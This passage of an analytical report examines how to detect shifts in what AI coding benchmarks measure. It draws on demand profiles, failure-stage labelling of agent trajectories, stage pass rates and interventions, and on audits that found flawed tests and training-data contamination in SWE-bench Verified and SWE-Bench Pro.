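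The supplement to the *Nature* version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) adds further checks. Another large model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.83, and a much smaller Llama model reached 0.74. GPT-4o's ratings hardly changed when the answer options were reordered. Some large disagreements remained. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the human consensus was that no knowledge of applied science was required, while GPT-4o rated that demand at 4. High agreement shows that people and models interpret the rubrics similarly, but it doesn't show that a rated demand affects success.

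### What the profiles revealed about benchmarks

The profiles showed two common problems. Some benchmarks lacked sensitivity because their questions covered only a narrow range of levels of the intended ability. Three tests of reasoning about time had this problem. Others lacked specificity because they also made heavy demands on other abilities. A set of civil service examination questions, which its designers present as a test of logical reasoning, required considerable competence in most of the other abilities.

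A pair of mathematics benchmarks in the 2026 supplement shows how this can mislead. RIMO-N consists of olympiad problems with numerical answers, while RIMO-P consists of similar problems that require written proofs. Models did worse on the proofs, and the designers attributed this to weak mathematical reasoning. But the two sets required similar reasoning. The proofs also required more comprehension and especially more written expression, and they were graded differently, so any of these differences could have contributed to the drop.

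Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to measure a model's ability. On each scale, ability is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is rated higher. On knowledge of the natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many more level-5 questions would lower its average to below 40% but leave the ability estimate at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike estimates from factor analysis or the usual item response models. Both properties are useful for comparing models released years apart.

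To find out how well the profiles predict success, the researchers trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models. They measured accuracy as the chance that a question the model got right would receive a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The supplement compares the full profile with simpler predictors:

| Information used for prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
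|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o's single rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full profile is clearly better than a single difficulty rating on both familiar and new tasks, but its lead shrinks to 0.05 on entirely new benchmarks. Much of what makes an unfamiliar question hard is apparently general difficulty, which doesn't help identify the skill that limits the score.

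### Comparing solved and unsolved tasks

To look for a construct shift, an evaluator can rate every task on the skills named in the claim, and then compare the tasks that each generation of models solves with those it doesn't. Suppose a benchmark has 100 bug-fixing tasks. Half make high demands on searching the code, half make high demands on reasoning about the repair, and 25 tasks make high demands on both. An older model solves 45 tasks and a newer one solves 74. The table shows what share of each group of tasks has a high demand:

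| High demand on | Older model: solved | Older model: unsolved | Newer model: solved | Newer model: unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the code | 20% | 75% | 47% | 58% |
| Reasoning about the repair | 38% | 60% | 38% | 85% |

Solved and unsolved tasks differ most clearly in how much searching they require for the older model, and in how much reasoning they require for the newer one. We would expect this pattern if the bottleneck had moved from locating faults to repairing them. A claim that the benchmark mainly measures skill at locating faults now needs revising.

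The two demands in this example are unrelated, but in real benchmarks, tasks that require more searching often require more reasoning too, and some pairs of ADeLe scales correlate above 0.8. A more careful comparison holds one demand constant. Suppose the older model solves 22 of the 25 tasks that are low on both demands but only 6 of the 25 that are high on searching alone. Both groups are low on reasoning, so reasoning demands can't explain the difference. Such comparisons require many tasks, and if almost every task that is high on one demand is also high on the other, the benchmark can't separate the two skills.

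The rater should not know which tasks the models solved, and the rubric and rater should stay the same for every model generation. Otherwise readers could mistake a change in the ratings for a change in the models.

### Ratings on agent tasks

ADeLe's questions are text-only, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of them involve the interaction and adaptive decisions typical of agent work. No published study appears to have applied its scales to an agent benchmark. In the closest work, *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) had language models rate coding tasks on 15 other features, including the complexity of the repair and how easy it is to verify. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had checked, the ratings predicted success on new tasks with an accuracy of 0.84 on the same measure, compared with 0.72 when using only each agent's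 average success rate. On three other coding benchmarks, the ratings raised accuracy by 0.06 to 0.09.

Ratings based only on the task description did worse on SWE-bench Verified, at 0.79. Adding the reference solution, the tests and the state of the repository raised the figure to 0.85 in that comparison, so raters of agent tasks should see all of this material. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) uses measurable features of the reference repair, the repository and the bug report instead of AI raters. It also finds that these features predict success, but it discusses only briefly how their influence varies with difficulty, the question that matters most for construct shift.

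In its present form, the statistical model that Ge and colleagues use can't detect a shift. It combines a task's features into one difficulty and gives each agent one ability, so it treats the same tasks as hardest for every agent. To detect a shift, an evaluator would have to estimate each feature's weight separately for weaker and stronger agents and see whether the weights differ.

### Why a demand is not a cause

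Zhou and colleagues say their method gives causal explanations. If a model's ability is 2 on a scale where the task demands 4, they attribute the failure to that ability. But the ratings describe the task and don't show what went wrong in the attempt. On a task with a high search demand, an agent may find the right file immediately and then fail because its repair broke something else. The ratings also don't account for any search tool in the harness.

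Failures can also come from tendencies rather than missing abilities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) studied tendencies that can cause failure when they are either too strong or too weak, such as risk aversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Measures of tendencies and abilities together predicted success better than either alone. An agent that gives up too early could fail a task well within its abilities, and a demand profile would wrongly suggest that it lacked whichever skill the task demanded most.

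Ge and colleagues are more cautious about their own results, which they describe as predictive. They suggest testing for causes by creating versions of a task that differ in only one respect. For example, if telling the agent which file contains the fault turns many failures into passes, searching was limiting the score. A demand profile can show which tasks are worth testing this way, and trajectories can show at which stage the agent failed.

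## Finding the stage where runs fail and testing it

Trajectories, unlike demand profiles, show the stage at which each failed run went wrong, so evaluators can see whether weak and strong models fail at different stages. Evaluators can then modify the suspected stage and check whether the score changes.

### Labelling failed runs

Evaluators first divide the task into stages that every successful run must complete. For bug fixing, these could be finding the right file, finding the right lines, writing the repair and checking it. They label each failed run with the earliest stage the agent got wrong. An agent that edits the wrong file also fails the tests, but counting this as a checking failure would hide the cause. People then label a sample of these runs without seeing the existing labels, which shows how reliable those labels are. Finally, evaluators compare models of different strength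 in the same harness.

The list of stages determines which failures the analysis can reveal. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 48 tasks that each require updating a Python project from one release to the next, with the release notes as instructions. A language model sorted the failed runs by type. More than 60% of GPT-5's failures came from misreading or not following the instructions, while smaller models in the same family failed more often through wrong code, misused tools and syntax errors. The figure is tentative because GPT-5 failed only 38 tasks in this harness and Le and colleagues haven't yet checked the labels against human judgement. A list of stages that begins with finding the file has no place for such failures, so an agent that misreads the bug report and then edits the right function would count as failing to write the repair.

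The stages also need an order. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) used GPT-5 as a judge to sort failures on a harder set of coding tasks into types such as wrong solution, incorrect file and tool use. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had similar scores (25.9% and 22.7%) but failed in very different ways. Tool misuse accounted for 70% of GPT-5's failures and only 18% of Claude Opus 4.1's, while wrong solutions accounted for 11% and 37%. An agent can misuse a tool while searching or while editing, so these types don't show how far each run got. The judge also read only the last 20 turns of each run, so it could miss an earlier mistake.

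Limits on run length also affect such profiles. In the runs that Deng and colleagues analysed, each agent had at most 50 turns and $2, and GPT-5 submitted no repair in 394 of its 541 labelled failures. GPT-5 scored 41.8% in their main results, for which they mention no cost limit. Some of the analysed failures may therefore reflect the budget as much as the model.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the harness should stay the same across models. The researchers built a harness whose parts they could change one at a time. They ran it with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model, with 30, 120 and 550 billion (B) parameters, and with Mistral-Medium-3.5, a 128B model from another developer. In one setting, the context held 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and the harness did nothing to shorten the history. Most runs filled the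 context while the agent was still looking for the fault. The 550B model solved 6.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, fewer than the 30B model's 9.4%. When the harness shortened and summarised old material, the 550B model solved 55.6% and the 30B model 21.2%.

The score in the first setting mostly reflected how much an agent could do before its context filled up, which put the most capable Nemotron model last. If an evaluator had run the smaller model in one setting and the larger model in the other, the models would have failed at different stages for reasons unrelated to their skills.

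### Defining the stages from the reference repair

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, developed a method called TRAJEVAL that labels failures without a judge. It compares each run with the reference repair, the change that the project's own developers made. On SWE-bench Verified, this changes 1.4 files and 2.1 functions on average (a function is a named block of code). TRAJEVAL calculates three proportions:

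- Search recall is the share of the changed files that the agent opened. If F* is the set of changed files and F is the set of files the agent opened, this is |F* ∩ F| / |F*|.
- Read recall is the share of the changed functions that the agent saw.
- Edit recall is the share of the changed functions that the agent edited.

A failed run is classified by the first stage at which recall is below one half. Low search recall makes it a search failure, low read recall a read failure, and low edit recall an edit-target failure. All other failures are edit-quality failures, in which the agent edited the right functions but the repair still didn't pass.

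Kim and colleagues applied this to 16,758 trajectories from seven models and three harnesses, on two benchmarks. The table shows the results for SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-agent harness, as percentages of the failures that TRAJEVAL could label:

| Model | Score | Failures labelled | Search | Read | Edit target | Edit quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 163 of 170 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
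| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 162 of 198 | 8.6% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.2% | 187 of 194 | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 52.6% | 231 of 237 | 11.7% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.0% | 249 of 275 | 17.7% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 362 of 426 | 25.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 253 of 434 | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% |

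For the five stronger models, about two thirds of failures happened after the agent had edited the right functions. This share hardly changed between scores of 45% and 66%. The two weakest models failed much more often at earlier stages, especially at finding the right files.

The figures for the weakest models are the least certain. TRAJEVAL leaves out runs that ended before the agent produced a usable record of reading or editing, which removes 181 of Qwen3-8B's 434 failures. If all 181 were search failures, search would account for 66% of that model's failures instead of 41%.

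Some of the edit-quality labels are also doubtful. Kim and colleagues sorted all 914 edit-quality failures in this table into narrower types. In 17.6% of them, the agent reportedly edited the wrong function in the right file, and in another 1.8% it never edited the right file. Neither type fits the edit-quality label, which requires the agent to have edited at least half of the right functions. Even without these cases, edit quality would still account for more than half of the failures of each of the five stronger models.

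Using the reference repair as the standard assumes that there is only one right place to fix a bug. The evidence for this is good, at least on easier tasks. In 94% of the 350 tasks that two or more models solved, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions. This comparison isn't possible for tasks that no model has solved. The standard also has to be narrow. When Kim and colleagues widened it to include code that calls the changed functions or is called by them, nearly all failures counted as search failures, because agents rarely open every related file.

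In a third of the edit-quality failures, the agent found the right place to edit but got the logic wrong. In another 40%, it reached the right code but then stopped working coherently, which Kim and colleagues call coherence collapse. In one run, GPT-5 had to correct how the web framework Django interprets two-digit years in dates. It tried to edit the right file four times. The first two edits contained the wrong logic, and the next two failed because the text it was trying to replace no longer existed. GPT-5 then gave up on that file and submitted a change to an unrelated one. A second person who sorted 100 of these failures agreed well with the automatic rule on the broad types (0.80 after allowing for chance), but this check doesn't cover the four stages.

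Coherence collapse matters for construct shift because writing a repair and keeping it over many steps are different skills. The bottleneck could move from one skill to the other while edit quality remained the largest group in the table. Other failures in this group may be correct repairs that a flawed test rejected, and only an audit of the tasks can reveal them.

### A different pattern on another benchmark

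PolyBench Verified has 382 tasks from 20 projects written in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. With the same harness and models, runs fail earlier on it than on SWE-bench Verified. Search accounts for 47% of all failures, compared with 19% on SWE-bench Verified, and edit quality accounts for 19%, compared with 57%. GPT-5 failed most often at reading (41% of its failures), meaning it opened the right files but missed the relevant functions. Search failures make up 99% of Qwen3-8B's failures. That model never used the harness's file-editing tools on this benchmark and worked only through shell commands, so its problem may have been the tools as well as the search.

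A finding that GPT-5 "is limited by the quality of its repairs" therefore applies specifically to its performance on SWE-bench Verified. The main type of failure can also depend on the harness. For Qwen3-Coder-480B on SWE-bench Verified, read failures were the largest group (40%) in a harness that offers only a command line, but edit quality was by far the largest in both other harnesses.

### Failures across three sizes of one model

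The models in the TRAJEVAL table come from two developers and differ in many ways besides strength. Comparing sizes of a single model removes some of these differences. To study failure stages, Fan and colleagues gave every model a 128,000-token context, a planning tool and tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each model attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once. GPT-5.5 then labelled the earliest failed stage of each unsuccessful run, given the bug report, the files that the reference repair changes, the agent's own repair and the last part of the trajectory.

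| Model | Score | Failures | Finding the file | Finding the lines | Writing the repair | Checking the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 374 | 56.3% | 9.1% | 32.4% | 2.1% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 280 | 44.3% | 8.9% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 171 | 16.4% | 11.7% | 64.9% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 157 | 16.0% | 16.7% | 60.3% | 7.1% |

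Three people checked the judge's work on 200 trajectories. The judge agreed with them on about 94% of more than 15,000 labels, but almost all of those labels describe what the agent was doing at a single step. Only 50 marked the stage where a run failed. On these, agreement ranged from 87.5% to 100%, depending on the person. Even if all 50 had matched, an error rate of up to about 6% would remain plausible. Because no two people labelled the same run, the check can't show whether people agree about where a run first went wrong.

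In the table, the smallest model fails mostly at finding the file, the largest fails mostly at writing the repair, and the middle one fails equally often at both. Fan and colleagues correctly conclude that the dominant failure stage shifts with capability. But the dominant failure stage isn't always the bottleneck skill, so the table may not show construct shift, even though it appears to.

### From failures to stage pass rates

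A run that fails to find the right file can't go on to fail at writing the repair, so early failures hide later ones. Evaluators can correct for this with the stage pass rate, the share of runs that pass a stage among those that reach it. Fan and colleagues don't calculate these rates, but their percentages are precise enough to recover the number of failures at each stage, which gives the rates.

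Take the 30B model. The judge labelled 373 of its 374 failures, which leaves 499 usable runs. Of these, 210 failed to find the file and 289 succeeded, for a pass rate of 0.58. Another 34 failed to find the lines, which left 255 runs that reached the writing stage. Of those, 121 failed and 134 succeeded, for a pass rate of 0.53. The last 8 failures came at the checking stage. The same steps for the 550B model give this comparison:

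| Stage | Failures, 30B | Failures, 550B | Share of the fall in failures | Pass rate, 30B | Pass rate, 550B | Share of the log gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the file | 210 | 28 | 90% | 0.58 | 0.94 | 51% |
| Finding the lines | 34 | 20 | 7% | 0.88 | 0.96 | 9% |
| Writing the repair | 121 | 111 | 5% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 38% |
| Checking the repair | 8 | 12 | −2% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 3% |

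The score is the product of the four pass rates, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The last column uses this to divide the score's growth among the stages. The score grew by a factor of 2.6. Finding the file contributed a factor of 1.63 and writing the repair a factor of 1.44.

The larger model is better both at finding the file and at writing the repair. It reached the writing stage 452 times, compared with 255 for the smaller model, and failed there in about a quarter of attempts rather than nearly half. Comparing only the number of writing failures, 111 against 121, would miss most of the improvement in writing and credit nearly all of the progress to finding the file. The score would have risen from 25% to 41% if only file-finding had improved, and to 36% if only writing had. With both improvements, it rose to 66%.

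The pass rates also change the diagnosis for the smallest model (30B). Finding the file accounts for 56% of its failures, but its pass rate there (0.58) is slightly higher than its pass rate at writing (0.53), a gap small enough to be chance. The two rates are 0.75 and 0.64 at 120B, and 0.94 and 0.75 at 550B, so writing is the weakest stage at every size. The 30B model's score reflects the two skills about equally, while the 550B model's score mainly reflects writing. The construct therefore shifts only partially, and by less than the failure percentages suggest.

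The 550B model probably has to repair harder faults than the 30B model does because it locates more of them, like the newer agent in the earlier example. Its pass rate of 0.75 therefore probably understates its advantage in writing, and the 51% share for finding the file is probably too high. An evaluator with access to the individual runs could compare the two models only on tasks where both reached the writing stage.

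The split also depends on how the harness manages context. Fan and colleagues ran the same models with five context-management methods, and the figures above come from the one that combines all the techniques. Of the five, that method has the highest share of file-finding failures for the 30B model and the lowest for the 550B model. With the method that only cuts old tool output, finding the file accounts for 73% of the fall in failures and 40% of the log gain, while writing accounts for 44% of the log gain. The evidence suggests that both skills contributed substantially, but it doesn't show which contributed more.

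### Why the two studies point to different stages

The two studies cover almost the same range of scores on the same 500 tasks. In the TRAJEVAL table, Qwen3-235B scores 45% and GPT-5 scores 66%. In the Nemotron table, the 120B model scores 44% and the 550B model scores 66%. But by the same calculation, most of the gain comes from different stages in the two pairs. Between the Nemotron models, finding the file and the lines accounts for 63% of the log gain. Between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, all the stages up to editing the right functions account for 27%, and the quality of the edit accounts for the other 73%.

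Part of the difference may come from how each study defines finding a file. TRAJEVAL counts a file as found once the agent has opened it, which is lenient because agents open 8 to 12 times as many files as they need. In the Nemotron study, the judge decides whether the agent identified the right file. About 24% of the 120B model's runs ended without an edit, and these probably make up many of its file-finding failures. The models and harnesses also differ, so the definitions may not explain everything.

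Two groups of models can therefore pass through the same scores while improving at different things, or they can appear to improve at different things because their evaluators defined the boundaries between stages differently. To show a shift over time, an evaluator has to apply the same definitions to every generation of models, which may mean relabelling old trajectories.

### Changing one stage at a time

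An intervention tests whether improving the suspected stage would raise the score. The evaluator makes that stage easier or harder, keeps everything else the same, and reruns the same tasks.

We can use the stage pass rates to estimate how much the score would rise if one stage always succeeded. If the harness gives the agent the name of the faulty file, so that it never fails to find it, and the other pass rates stay the same, the 550B model's score should rise from 66% to 70% (0.658 / 0.944), and the 30B model's from 25% to 44%. If the writing stage always succeeded, the scores would rise to 87% and 48%. These are upper estimates, because the tasks on which agents can't find the file are probably also harder to repair.

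A gain close to the prediction would confirm that the stage limits the score about as much as the pass rates imply. A much smaller gain would mean that the runs labeled as failing at this stage had other problems that would have made them fail later anyway. A larger gain would mean that difficulty at this stage was also causing failures labeled as belonging to later stages, for example because a long search left the agent with too little context to write a good repair.

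#### Taking away planning or tools

Fan and colleagues made the task harder by removing parts of their harness. With planning switched on, the agent keeps a list of steps that the harness shows it before every turn. The table gives the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Full harness | Without planning | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
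| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

Removing planning nearly halved the smallest model's score and made no statistically significant difference to the others. The judge attributed 74% of the 30B model's failures to finding the file, up from 56%. But a to-do list doesn't show where the fault is. Without the list, the typical run lasted 5 turns instead of 40, and 69% of runs ended without an edit, up from 28%. Many of these runs failed at the file-finding stage because the agent stopped early. The stage label identifies where a run failed, but the agent may have lacked persistence rather than search skill.

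The results without the special tools are more mixed. The 30B model often tried to use tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended this way. The 550B model did better with only a command line, by a statistically significant margin. It could combine several operations in one command, so the extra tools had apparently been slowing it down.

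Mistral-Medium-3.5 is about as strong as the 550B model, but it lost 23 points. Fan and colleagues trace the loss mainly to the stages before the repair, because file-finding failures rose from 25 to 113. Judging by the stage pass rates, writing suffered almost as much. The rate for finding the file fell from 0.95 to 0.77 (49% of the log loss), and the rate for writing fell from 0.79 to 0.66 (44%). This is plausible because the command-line version also removed the editing tools and the automatic check for errors after each edit. With several things changed at once, the comparison can't isolate the effect of one stage.

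Removing a support also doesn't test whether adding one would help. Mistral's loss when the tools were removed shows that the model relies on them, but not that better tools would help it, since it already found the right file 95% of the time with the full harness.

#### Restoring repairs that the agent overwrote

In 97 of the edit-quality failures that Kim and colleagues examined, the agent wrote something close to the reference repair and later overwrote or damaged it. In 30 of these, the earlier version matched the reference closely, and in 5 it was identical. Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on those five versions, and all passed.

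This result was certain in advance because the reference repair passes the tests by design. More importantly, the identical versions show that in those five runs the agent could write a correct repair but failed because it didn't keep it. The experiment doesn't show that an agent could have known when to stop. Kim and colleagues propose freezing an edit once it passes the tests, but the agent never sees the tests that decide the result, so it would have to rely on its own tests.

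Saving all 30 close matches would also have little effect on the score. The seven models made 3,500 attempts in total, so the average would rise by 0.9 points. Overwriting good repairs is a weakness, but on this evidence it isn't the main limit on the score.

#### Confirming that a file is relevant

Kim and colleagues also reran GPT-5 on all 500 tasks with a hint. Whenever the agent opened a file that the reference repair changes, the harness flagged the file to the agent as relevant. The score rose from 66.0% to 70.6%, a statistically significant gain.

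This gain must have come mostly from runs that weren't search failures. Only 11 of GPT-5's labelled failures were search failures, so perfect search could have added about two points, and the hint couldn't help an agent that never opened the right file. The most likely source is the 34 edit-target failures, in which GPT-5 saw the right functions but edited something else. Knowing that it was in the right file may have stopped it from looking elsewhere. Even with the hint, 29% of the tasks remained unsolved, as we would expect if edit quality is the main limit.

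Real users don't have a reference repair, so Kim and colleagues tried a substitute based on running several agents in parallel. The harness confirmed a file as relevant if at least three of the six other models had opened it during their own attempts at the task. GPT-5's score rose three points to 69.0%, as it solved 39 tasks it had failed before and failed 24 it had solved. The gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Only about half of the confirmed files were relevant, and misleading confirmations may have caused some of the new failures.

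#### Handing over the right files

The most direct way to test whether runs fail at finding files is to give the model the right files at the start. The original SWE-bench experiments in 2023 did this in the "oracle" setting. The models of the time weren't agents; they received the bug report and some files and had to write the repair in one go. Even with the right files, the best of them solved only about 5% of the tasks, so finding the files can't have been the only obstacle.

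Repeating this test with agents from several generations would be a good way to detect a construct shift. The Nemotron pass rates suggest a gain of up to 18 points for the 30B model and up to 4 points for the 550B model. Gains of roughly that size would be direct evidence that finding the file had stopped limiting the score. If both models gained only a few points, finding the file was never a major limit, and the 30B model couldn't have written most of the repairs in its 210 failures at that stage even if it had found the file.

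## Auditing the unsolved tasks and the suspicious passes: SWE-bench

Stage labels and interventions depend on the grader having been right to fail a run, which became less likely on SWE-bench as scores rose. By early 2026, many of the tasks that strong agents still failed had tests that rejected correct repairs, and agents were passing some of these tasks by using information that wasn't in the task description.

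### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The projects' developers had written its tests to check particular changes, so some tests accepted only the developers' own version of a repair. Some bug reports could reasonably be read in several ways, but the tests covered only one. Other tests failed because of the operating system or the Python version. These problems made the benchmark understate agents' abilities.

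In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

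### What the reviewers found in Verified

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw that any of them reported. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

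| Verdict | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the description doesn't give | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has an over-strict test. According to the bug report, pylint's diagrams ignore type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. The project's developers fixed this with a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, even though the name isn't in the report. An agent that makes the diagrams display the types correctly but gives its helper a different name will fail because the tests crash on loading.

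In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover more than the bug report describes. The report describes one missing solution in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The developers' change fixed that problem and two others, and the tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Both tasks contain hidden requirements, so a failure on either is weak evidence that an agent can't repair bugs. But the 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, so the known flaws affect 82 of 500 tasks, or 16.4%. The research group Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

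The audit also had no comparison group. All 82 flawed tasks had passed the 2024 review, so two groups of experts disagreed about them. The later group may have examined the tasks more carefully, but reviewers who know that a strong model keeps failing a task may also be more willing to blame its tests. Including a sample of tasks that o3 solved reliably would have shown how often the reviewers found fault with those tasks too.

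### Passes that the description can't explain

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and then implemented it.

The release notes for Django 4.1 describe this parameter, so the model may have learned about it from ordinary documentation rather than from the benchmark. An experienced Django programmer might know it too. Either way, knowledge from after the task's date helped the model meet a requirement that it couldn't have worked out from the bug report.

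To find out how widespread such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task in Verified, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, reference repair and tests. It had 15 turns to get task-specific details out of the other model and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new information each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the details away itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

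All three models reproduced either the reference repair or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced one repair when given the task's identifier and a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another repair word for word. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, produced the new text pattern in a Django repair and the line numbers where it belonged.

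These results prove exposure, but they don't show how it affected scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model showed strong contamination on. A model may recite a fix under persistent questioning without drawing on that memory while working through the code. It may also fail to recite the fix but still remember a detail that the tests require. OpenAI says models are more likely to succeed on problems they have seen in training, but it doesn't say by how much.

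### Where the scale should have stopped

An agent that solved all 418 tasks outside the flawed group and failed all 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, so any higher score includes passes on flawed tasks. Anthropic reported scores well above 83.6% in its system cards (a developer's reports on how it tested its models) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

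| Model | Score on Verified | Tasks passed, on average | Flawed tasks passed, at least | Share of the 82 flawed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 404 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 469.5 | 51.5 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 477.5 | 59.5 | 73% |

These minimums assume that the model passed every sound task. The true numbers are probably higher, and even a score below the ceiling can include passes on flawed tasks. If the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved all belong to the flawed group, they contributed 6.2 points to its score.

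The same arithmetic limits how much of the late progress can have come from sound tasks. Mythos 5 passed 73.5 more tasks than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 passed no flawed tasks, at least 59.5 of the additional passes (81%) were on flawed tasks. If it passed 31 of them, as GPT-5.2 may have done, the minimum falls to 28.5 (39%). An agent that already solves every sound task can't raise its score by getting better at repairing the bugs that the reports describe, because its score is limited by information that the reports leave out.

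An agent can sometimes pass a flawed task without recalling that information from memory. It may guess a function's name from the project's conventions, or do more than the report asks. In the SymPy task, an agent that read about only one of the three problems could fix them all by thoroughly rewriting the faulty function. Thoroughness is part of good engineering, so some passes above 83.6% reflect a skill that users would want, but the score alone doesn't distinguish these passes from recalled ones.

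### SWE-Bench Pro and its stated requirements

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in 2025. Deng and colleagues designed Pro to avoid both of Verified's problems. To limit contamination, they drew the 731 public tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code commercially. They kept another 858 tasks secret for later checks and took 276 more from private code bought from startups. Pro's tasks are also larger. The average reference repair changes 107 lines in 4.1 files, while 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

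To address hidden requirements, people rewrote the task descriptions and added a list of what the tests would check and the names of any functions the tests would call. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score dropped from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Some of the drop may occur because detailed specifications help in general. But if leaving out details can eliminate two thirds of an agent's passes, a model that has memorized those details has a large advantage on a benchmark that omits them.

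OpenAI's contamination probe found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model reproduced a complete reference repair word for word. The best models' scores on Pro's public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Part of that rise comes from a low starting figure. The 23.3% is GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort under the $2 limit that Deng and colleagues set for their failure analysis. Measured from the 43.6% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored in their main results, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57. The harness also affects scores. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety got 38.3% from GPT-5.4 mini with a plain command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's own Codex.

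### What the reviewers found in Pro

OpenAI audited Pro later in 2026 with a different procedure. An automated filter checked the descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and looked at how models had failed. They repeated this several times, and then a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference repair before looking at the filter's analysis.

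The review by agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Both reviews sorted the flaws into four main types:

- The tests insist on details of the code that the description doesn't specify.
- The description omits requirements that the tests enforce and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
- The description points toward the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.
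- The tests check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass.

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% are broken, an agent that failed every broken task could score at most 70%, so a score of 80.3% includes at least 10 points from broken tasks.

Those 10 points don't all call for guessing or recall, because a test that checks too little makes a task easier. The engineers most often chose this label for tasks amounting to 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the other review. Setting these tasks aside gives a lower estimate of the points that agents must have earned against a hidden or misleading requirement:

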